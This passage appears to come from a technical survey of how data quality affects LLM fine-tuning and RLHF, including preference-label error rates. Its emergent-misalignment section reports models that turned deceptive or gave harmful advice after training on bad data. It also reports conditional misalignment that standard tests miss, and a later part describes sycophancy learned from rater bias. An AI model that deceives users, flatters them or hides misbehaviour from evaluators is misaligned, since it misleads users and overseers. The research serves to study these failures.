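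The model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when static noise altered 70% of the digits in every worked example, and failed only at around 90%. If the replacements are spread evenly over the other nine digits, the right digit is still nearly four times as common as any particular wrong one at 70% noise, but no more common than the others at 90%, which helps to explain the result.

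Dynamic noise was more destructive. When the program altered new numbers with a probability above 0.5, the model failed at every task. It already struggled to find the median of a list when the probability was above 0.3. These rates aren't directly comparable with the static ones, because one altered number can spoil many later steps and make the solution longer. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model normally checks each step against several earlier ones, which works only if most of them are sound. A model trained to give only the final sum had no such protection, and its accuracy fell linearly to zero as the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%.

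A similar distinction appears in natural-language solutions, though they are messier than additions. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment in which disrupting the structure of worked solutions did more harm than corrupting their content. They also describe a study suggesting that keeping some mistaken steps may help a model learn to check its work and backtrack. These effects may explain why the s1 dataset worked so well with barely half its solutions correct.

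### Wrong solutions in a familiar style

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, went further and trained models only on solutions with wrong final answers. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each problem in several standard datasets, and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the right solutions, the wrong ones, or correct solutions written by people. The scores are percentages of test problems solved, at the best point in each training run:

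| Test | Model | Human, correct | Gemma, wrong | Gemma, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP (code) | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | Gemma-2-2B | none available | 16 | 36 |

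Fine-tuning on wrong solutions written by a model gave better results than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people, on every test where both were available. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to familiarity. Gemma-2-2B's training loss started at 0.58 on the wrong solutions and 0.86 on the human ones, so the human text was less probable under the model before training. When they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions for MATH, training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 30% to 37%, its best result.

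The other part of the explanation is that many of the "wrong" solutions were mostly right. The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and judged that six had only minor problems. They also read ten with right answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. A wrong final answer is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, at least on these problems. On Countdown, however, where the sequence of operations must be exact, training on right solutions gave more than twice the score of training on wrong ones.

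Human solutions were also an easy baseline to beat on MATH. Gemma-2-2B already solved 17% of the test problems when given four examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on 7,500 human solutions did no better than this, and fine-tuning on the wrong solutions did better by 2 points, or ten problems.

Thoroughly bad solutions, by contrast, with almost nothing in them worth learning, lowered accuracy almost in proportion to their share of the training data. The team had Gemma-2-27B write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its correct solutions in varying proportions. Gemma-2-2B solved 23% of the MATH problems when the training data contained no bad solutions, and 18%, 14%, 12% and 8% when they made up 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of it. A straight line from 23% to 8% would pass through about 19%, 15% and 12% at the three intermediate shares.

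### Emergent misalignment

The baseline predicts errors only on the kinds of prompt that had bad demonstrations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an exception when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

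Insecure code isn't the only training data that can cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect with wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect can also arise without imitation, since o3-mini, a reasoning model, became misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers.

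To find out why, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became stronger in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad demonstrations strengthens a malicious one because this makes all of them more probable at once, which reduces the loss efficiently. The model then also takes on that persona's other habits. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

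If this is right, ordinary mistakes should be less dangerous than bad advice that all seems to come from the same kind of character, because a malicious writer is no more likely than a careless one to get the date of the Statue of Liberty wrong. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) offers mildly reassuring evidence on human-written text. Fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on model-written question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. But no one in these experiments trained a model on contractors' honest mistakes.

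Researchers have found no single safe share of bad data. In the OpenAI experiments, mixing correct and incorrect answers from the same field produced misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Ouyang, T and Jin found no misalignment in any field at 50% bad data, and none from bad code even at 90%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) gives one reason to expect such variation. It reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that these examples differ from model to model.

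A low rate of misaligned answers on the usual tests may also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, the rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. This model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

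This is a more serious case of the third row in the earlier table. Adding harmless conversations reduces the share of bad examples in the whole dataset, but every coding example is still bad, so the model can learn to behave badly on coding tasks while behaving well in conversation.

The same problem affects attempts to repair a model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues cut misalignment to 0.1% by fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used harmless conversations instead, and even after 10,000 of them a model could still be misaligned when a prompt resembled the original coding data. Good examples of the same kind as the bad ones are probably a better remedy, although Wang and colleagues did not test the secure code repair on prompts that resembled the coding data.

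### True answers that lead to false ones

Correct demonstrations can also cause errors. The experiments on factual questions with LLaMA-3-8B showed that training a model on facts it doesn't know can damage its recall of facts it does know.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same harm in Google's PaLM 2 and traced when it sets in. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and they did almost no harm until it learned them. Its accuracy on other questions then fell roughly in proportion to how many it had learned. When trained only on unknown facts, the model correctly answered 95.6% of questions about the facts it knew best if training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

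There are two main explanations for why training on unknown facts makes a model hallucinate. One is that the model learns to guess, because every demonstration gives a confident answer, even when the model has no basis for it. The other is that storing new facts overwrites old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations on Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Learning 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones reduced accuracy on other well-known facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak, while training on known facts alone caused no decline. When they taught the model facts about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", it began making mistakes about real cities like Milan. When the names were random strings of characters, a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. A habit of guessing should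 have caused errors in both cases, so this is good evidence for interference between similar facts.

Habit may still matter for questions that the model could never answer well. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, broke the answers in a real instruction dataset into separate claims, and tested which ones Qwen3-4B could already recall. They then built training sets that differed in the share of factual claims the model knew, and asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people:

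| Known claims in training | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Refusals (of 500) | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |

Raising the share of known claims in the training data from none to half barely changed accuracy. Removing all the unknown claims improved accuracy considerably, but largely because the model declined to answer more often, and it gave fewer correct facts in total. All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, so the model seems to have learned when to refuse from whether the other answers stayed within its knowledge.

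The overall share of unfamiliar facts may be the wrong thing to measure. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that hallucination depended more on whether all the examples of one type of knowledge were new than on the share of new facts in the whole dataset. The hallucinations also spread to other tasks. Fact-checking the demonstrations would not reveal this problem.

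### What SFT absorbs and what it spreads

SFT tolerates errors that the model can't predict. Altered digits, scattered wrong names and isolated slips in a long solution don't favour any one wrong answer, so the right answer usually remains the most likely. The model does learn to reproduce errors that go with a recognisable type of prompt. These errors can spread beyond those prompts if one change in the model, such as a stronger persona, makes many of them more probable at once. Unfamiliar facts cause harm by disrupting what the model had already learned.

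A developer who finds errors in 10% of a dataset needs to know where they are. Errors spread thinly over every topic may hardly affect the model. But if most of the answers about drug doses are wrong, the model will probably give wrong doses, and adding thousands of good recipes and poems will not fix that.

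## What makes a good preference dataset?

Accurate labels alone don't make a preference dataset good. Its comparisons also need to cover the prompts users will send and the answers the policy will generate during training. The two answers in a pair should differ in ways raters can see, and the raters should represent the people who will use the model.

### Coverage

Gaps in a preference dataset are more dangerous than gaps in a set of demonstrations, which usually do limited harm. If no demonstration deals with tax law, SFT does little to change the model's answers about tax law, and the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. But a reward model still scores the kinds of answer that are missing from its preference data, and RLHF moves the policy towards whatever scores well.

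Suppose all the comparisons about the Statue of Liberty are between answers of a few sentences, and raters prefer the ones that credit both Bartholdi and Eiffel. These labels don't determine how the reward model will score an answer that credits both men but adds ten invented quotations. If that score is high, the policy will learn to invent quotations, even though no rater approved of one. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out, a wrong score also does more harm the more often the policy gives that answer.

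Theorists measure coverage with a ratio:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution the dataset's answers came from. If a certain answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under $\mu$ and the trained policy gives it half the time, the ratio is 5,000, and the dataset probably has few or no examples of an answer that now matters a great deal.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if this ratio stays bounded for every possible policy. RLHF with a separate reward model needs the bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the starting model. This is because RLHF applies the KL penalty to fresh answers from the policy, and so to any answer that has become more common. With DPO, probability can drift to answers outside the dataset without affecting the loss.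 The paper also introduced a version of DPO that samples fresh, unlabelled answers to compute the penalty. It beat ordinary DPO at summarisation and stayed closer to the starting model.

A preference dataset needs the most coverage among the best answers. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where the rewards of the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, with β at 0.1, the best tenth of those answers make up 63% of the trained policy's output. The reward model therefore has to tell excellent answers from good ones, but excellent answers are rare in the data.

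A preference dataset also needs to cover the prompts the policy will be trained on. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Most decent reward models gave similarly good results. But performance dropped significantly when a reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts from the policy, and dropped most when it was built from a different line of models, a mismatch that better data alone might not fix. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave no improvement. The scores did predict how well a reward model could pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model (a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models), but that task doesn't change the policy.

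### On-policy data

Developers usually address poor coverage with on-policy data, which consists of comparisons between answers sampled from the model being trained. Lambert notes that people use the term loosely for preference data, so answers from a closely related model often count. Developers can repeat the process by training on one batch of comparisons, sampling new answers and having raters judge those. Meta, for example, collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

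This means preference data loses value with time. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and warns that data a team can't use promptly often goes stale. Demonstrations don't have this problem, because developers use them to train a base model with a loss that doesn't compare answers. A person or another model can write them in advance, though it helps if their style is familiar to the model being trained.

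On-policy pairs can be more useful than pairs of better answers. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they meant to improve, and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets. On medical prompts, the policy trained with the first reward model won 26.8% of comparisons against a stronger model, and the policy trained with the second won 22.4%. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve the score on HealthBench, a medical test with expert-written criteria. The team suspects the Gemini pairs taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to an AI judge. *CroCo* (2026) reports a similar pattern for DPO. Training EuroLLM-9B on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B, gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing, whereas training on its own answers helped in 10 of 14 settings.

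*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why on-policy sampling can need fewer preference pairs than a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, halving the policy's remaining error can take four times as many pairs. With on-policy sampling, each halving takes roughly the same number of new pairs, because every round moves the answers closer to the target and makes the next comparisons more informative. The proof assumes a simplified policy, large enough batches and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the more practical argument that training on a fixed set of comparisons can miss failures that arise only in the model's own outputs.

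On-policy data isn't always the better choice, though. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, either on a fixed set of answers from various models or on their own answers, and used the same preference model to label both. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares each answer with a reference answer, adjusted for length:

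| Model | Before | Fixed set | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, after one round on the fixed set | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse answers and later benefits more from high-quality ones. Zephyr fits this conclusion well. If a weak model's two answers to a prompt are bad in the same way, even a perfect label gives little information about what a good answer looks like. On-policy data has the same weakness for strong models at the top of the quality range, because it can't include excellent answers that the model never writes.

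### How many comparisons?

How much additional comparisons help depends on the dataset they come from. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on varying amounts of data from four public datasets. Doubling the data helped most with SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where accuracy on held-out pairs rose by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. Gains on the other three datasets were smaller, and the larger reward models gained less than the small ones.

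On RewardBench, a broader test, extra data often made no difference and sometimes made results worse. Results depended on how well the dataset matched the task. UltraFeedback was best for chat, Anthropic's HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, however many examples the researchers used. They report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This must refer to the safety questions or something close to them, because HH-RLHF stayed ahead on reasoning at every size.

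Those reward models are small and old, and later work shows that larger datasets can help. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, at 70 billion parameters. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on a reward model trained on a small seed set. Adding more checked pairs kept improving results, and about 290,000 were enough to beat the earlier record.

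Much of the checking concerned labels, so these results don't isolate coverage. But Liu and colleagues also considered coverage when choosing which pairs to check. In each of eight rounds, they found the human-checked pairs that the current reward model got wrong, searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs, and had language models label those, guided by human-labelled examples.

### Contrast between the two answers

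Two nearly identical answers give a rater little to judge and a reward model little to learn from. Developers can sometimes create pairs with a known difference. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asking for the poem without that rule. The developer can then pair both poems with the first prompt and label the one written to follow the rule as preferred, without asking a rater.

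It is less clear whether the two responses in a pair need very different wording. Shen, Sharma and Qin compared training on pairs of dissimilar responses with training on the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model, but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

There has been more argument about the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on different pairs. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, making the rejected one worse raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. The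 cleanest comparisons widened the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical, and the gain was 0.8 or 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. It reached 63.0 when trained on Tülu 3's own preference data, for which GPT-4o had picked the best answers from much larger models.

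Weak answers can improve a model through DPO even when imitating them through SFT makes it worse. In one experiment, SFT on answers from weaker models cut Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO with the same answers as the chosen ones raised it to 64.5. A toy experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model shows why. The model normally wrote about six bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81. SFT moves a model towards the example, whereas DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between the two answers, and can take it far beyond either.

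The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Geng and colleagues found that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helped only up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, so Pan and colleagues may have been widening gaps that were already big enough. Training on Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs, which ranked "low" answers over "worst" ones, still doubled the starting model's AlpacaEval 2 score of 12.7. Both teams also found that very weak chosen answers limited the gains.

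Researchers still disagree about whether chosen answers should be much better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues saw little further benefit from much better chosen answers, and training did harm when both answers came from models far stronger than the student and were close in quality. Pan and colleagues found large gains, but mostly on AlpacaEval 2. On grade-school maths and instruction following, going from "low" to "best" chosen answers added only about one point. A sensible minimum is a chosen answer about as good as the model's own and a rejected one that is clearly worse.

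### Whose preferences?

A reward model trained on everyone's labels learns an average preference, which may not match anyone's. Suppose 60% of users like brief answers, 40% like detailed ones, and each person picks the kind they like 90% of the time. The pooled labels favour brief answers 58% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a reward gap of 0.32. The real gap is 2.2 for each group, in opposite directions. If the policy starts out writing both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, it will end up writing brief answers 96% of the time. The users who like detailed answers will almost never get them, even though nobody labelled anything by mistake.

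The choice of raters can make this worse. If they all come from the 40%, the policy will write detailed answers almost every time, against the wishes of most users. The panel would still score very well on the usual measure, inter-rater agreement, with any two members agreeing on 82% of pairs. Two raters drawn from the whole population would agree on only 51%, barely above chance, because the population includes users with different preferences whom the first panel leaves out.

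A diverse panel of annotators improves the data even though it lowers agreement, but a single reward model trained on their pooled choices loses much of that benefit. To keep it, developers need to record which annotator made each choice, so that they can give different users different answers or at least decide openly whose preferences to follow.

Raters can also show a preference only if the answers differ in that respect. If both answers are brief, raters who like detail can't show that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that ordinary sampling produces answers too similar for models to learn people's varied preferences, which is another limit of on-policy data. Its dataset, Community Alignment, uses answers sampled to differ, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons,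 which helps distinguish differences in taste from mistakes.

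## How often are human preference labels wrong?

Estimates of the error rate in human preference data range from under 4% to almost 50%, largely because they measure different things. The most useful evidence, how often raters agree with each other, suggests that roughly 10% to 25% of individual labels are wrong, not counting an unknown number of mistakes that most raters would make in the same way.

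### Error and honest disagreement

Honest disagreement between raters is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In one disputed case, raters chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift.

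Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and listed the likely causes of each disagreement, often several for one pair. They listed differences in length and detail for 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. They listed mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant, for only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than rater error. Their method probably overstates this, because the text doesn't show whether a rater clicked carelessly, while almost any two answers differ in length or format. Still, counting every disagreement as a mistake would clearly be wrong.

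Whether a label is wrong also depends on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about. Choosing a helpful answer with a small falsehood over a truthful but less useful one could therefore be correct when labelling training data and an error in the final evaluation. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists vague instructions among the causes of disagreement, alongside ambiguous text and differences between annotators.

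### What agreement figures imply

Suppose every pair has a correct label, and two raters each pick it with probability $q$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time. By this formula, each was wrong about 16% of the time. This error rate is lower than the 27% disagreement rate because only one of the two labels is wrong when raters disagree. Disagreements contribute 13.5 percentage points to the error rate, and pairs that both raters got wrong contribute the other 2.5 or so.

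The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If raters were always right on 46% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but 27% of their labels would be wrong. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with any error rate from 16% to 27%, as long as the errors are independent and raters do no worse than chance on any pair. At 27%, all the errors would be on close calls, where they do less harm.

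This test cannot detect errors that raters share. Suppose the InstructGPT raters were as accurate as the formula implies, except that on a tenth of the pairs a confident falsehood fooled all of them. Their agreement would rise from 73% to 76%, and the formula would give an accuracy of 86%, although their true accuracy would have fallen to 76%.

High agreement shows that raters are consistent, but not necessarily that their labels are good. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters without giving them the first group's screening test, and these raters agreed with each other more often, 77% of the time. Agreement also varies by task. In *HREF* (2024), it averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task, but these figures compare each rater with the rest of a group, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

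### Published error rates

Most published error rates come from other methods. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* collected figures from earlier work and put the usual range at 20% to 40%. Its only figure for human labels comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, who had people compare chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Two other papers, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* and *RLTHF* (2025), used models to find suspicious labels in existing datasets. Each estimate depends on what the researchers compared the labels with:

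| Labels | Reported rate | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT training data | 16% to 27% | Calculated above from agreement between raters |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 19% to 37% | Another rater's choice |
| Various datasets, mostly labels from AI judges and reward models | 20% to 40% | Mostly human labels |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 20% | A model's preference |
| HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) | 25% | A model's preference |
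| HH-RLHF | 39% | Error-finding software |
| SHP (Reddit replies) | 48% | The same software |
| HelpSteer (rated answers) | 3.6% | The same software |

In the MT-Bench study, two raters disagreed on 19% of the votes when Zheng and colleagues excluded ties, and on 37% when they counted ties as a third option. The first rate implies that about 11% of votes were wrong, and the second implies about 22% if wrong votes are split evenly between the other two options. The 58 raters were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than crowd workers. *Impact of Preference Noise* incorrectly describes the MT-Bench figure as the share of wrong labels from crowd workers.

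The rest of the 20% to 40% range describes how often AI judges and reward models failed to match human labels. If a person picks the wrong answer and a reward model picks the right one, this method counts the mismatch as the reward model's error, so the range is a poor guide to how often people are wrong.

The estimate of 39% for HH-RLHF is weaker still. The researchers ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. They report no human check of these. HH-RLHF has only about 161,000 training pairs, half the number of samples, so they apparently ran Cleanlab on individual answers, labelling chosen ones good and rejected ones bad.

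Software that judges each answer separately would flag some correct labels as wrong even if every comparison were correct. When two answers about the Statue of Liberty are both accurate and clear, one of them still has to be labelled as rejected, and the software would flag that label as an error. If the quality of answers varies at random, the better of two answers will be below the median a quarter of the time, when both are, and the worse one will be above it just as often. A perfect judge of single answers would therefore contradict 25% of the labels in a dataset with no errors.

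The results for other datasets fit this explanation. The software flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of samples in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which all include ratings of individual answers, and far more in HH-RLHF and SHP, which consist of comparisons. The 39% figure is therefore better evidence of a mismatch between the method and the data than of how many comparisons are wrong.

An experiment gives some support to the *RLTHF* estimate of 25% for the same dataset. The researchers reversed every label that their model disagreed with, then trained a policy with DPO on the new labels. Its win rate against the SFT model was 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for a policy trained on the original labels. If reversing labels helped because it corrected more errors than it introduced, over half of the flagged labels were wrong, and the dataset's error rate is above 12.5%. The gain might also come from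 making the labels more uniform and so easier to learn. On TL;DR, reversing the flagged labels raised the win rate by only 0.8 points, too little to support a similar conclusion.

### Why raters make mistakes

Many labelling errors occur when the two answers are close in quality. While building their Skywork-Reward-V2 dataset, Liu and colleagues kept finding pairs for which even trained annotators couldn't confidently pick the better answer. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with human raters rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in quality between the two models being compared grew. Human raters presumably also agree with each other more often when the difference is larger.

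Tired raters also make errors on easy pairs, though the direct evidence comes from other kinds of labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Two increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of fatigue after an hour of work. These errors need not be random, since a tired rater may save effort by always picking the longer answer.

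A rater's state of mind could also bias labels in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work may change which answers people prefer, for example when the same workers move between screening disturbing content and comparing chatbot answers. Suppose calm raters are evenly split between a measured reply and a very comforting one, while distressed raters choose the comforting reply 80% of the time. If a third of the labels come from distressed raters, the comforting reply will win 60% of the comparisons, however many labels the developers collect. Checking how often raters agree won't reveal the bias if most of them work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect.

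There is better evidence that a confident tone misleads raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers then looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers admit that their own judgements may not be neutral. Still, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the results, since in a related test crowd workers gave a lower score to an answer written for a different prompt more than 97% of the time.

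Even when raters notice a falsehood, they may not give it much weight. Hosking and colleagues had one group score the overall quality of answers while another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, although this may be partly because better answers also sound more assured.

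Length is harder to classify as a source of error. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that raters tend to prefer longer answers, but it's impossible to tell from a label alone whether a rater wanted useful detail or was impressed by padding.

Raters are also more likely to prefer a response if it matches the user's views. Sharma and colleagues found this in a 2023 analysis of existing preference data, described by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. This error is a particular problem for RLHF because the policy can learn to agree with whatever view a prompt contains, and training can then strengthen that tendency.

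Finally, some answers are too hard for raters to check. Hosking and colleagues found that agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for whether an answer was a refusal but 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error. A rater can recognise a refusal at a glance but may need to look up several facts to find a false one. Liu and colleagues found that the only practical way to judge some pairs was to use language models with tools or pay for expensive experts.

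Help from a model doesn't guarantee a better label. When an MT-Bench rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had probably made a mistake, but others may have given up a correct choice because GPT-4's explanation was fluent. In a separate test with ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials.

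### Ratings without a preference

A label can be unreliable even when the rater is paying attention, because the rater may have no settled preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, base this argument on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. They found examples in PRISM, a dataset of conversations scored from 1 to 100. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (about a fifth) of the 683 cases where someone rated nearly identical exchanges twice. A change that large could easily reverse a close comparison, but usually not one between a good answer and a terrible one.

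Ghafouri and colleagues also used a second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were chosen because they were borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if a majority scored it above 50. Their abstract reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed this label for 18.6% of prompts.

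The appendix gives a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the labels for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed 11 labels. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine the results of two opposite filters. Neither percentage is an error rate for preference labels, because the raters scored single prompts, not pairs of answers. With so many borderline prompts, some labels would also change if the researchers removed half the raters at random.

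Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and concluded that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency. This conclusion depends on their measure of consistency, which compares how much a person's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. By this measure, someone who rates every privacy risk as serious can look more consistent than someone who carefully distinguishes between mild and serious ones. The repeated greeting is better evidence of unreliability, because it did not change between ratings.

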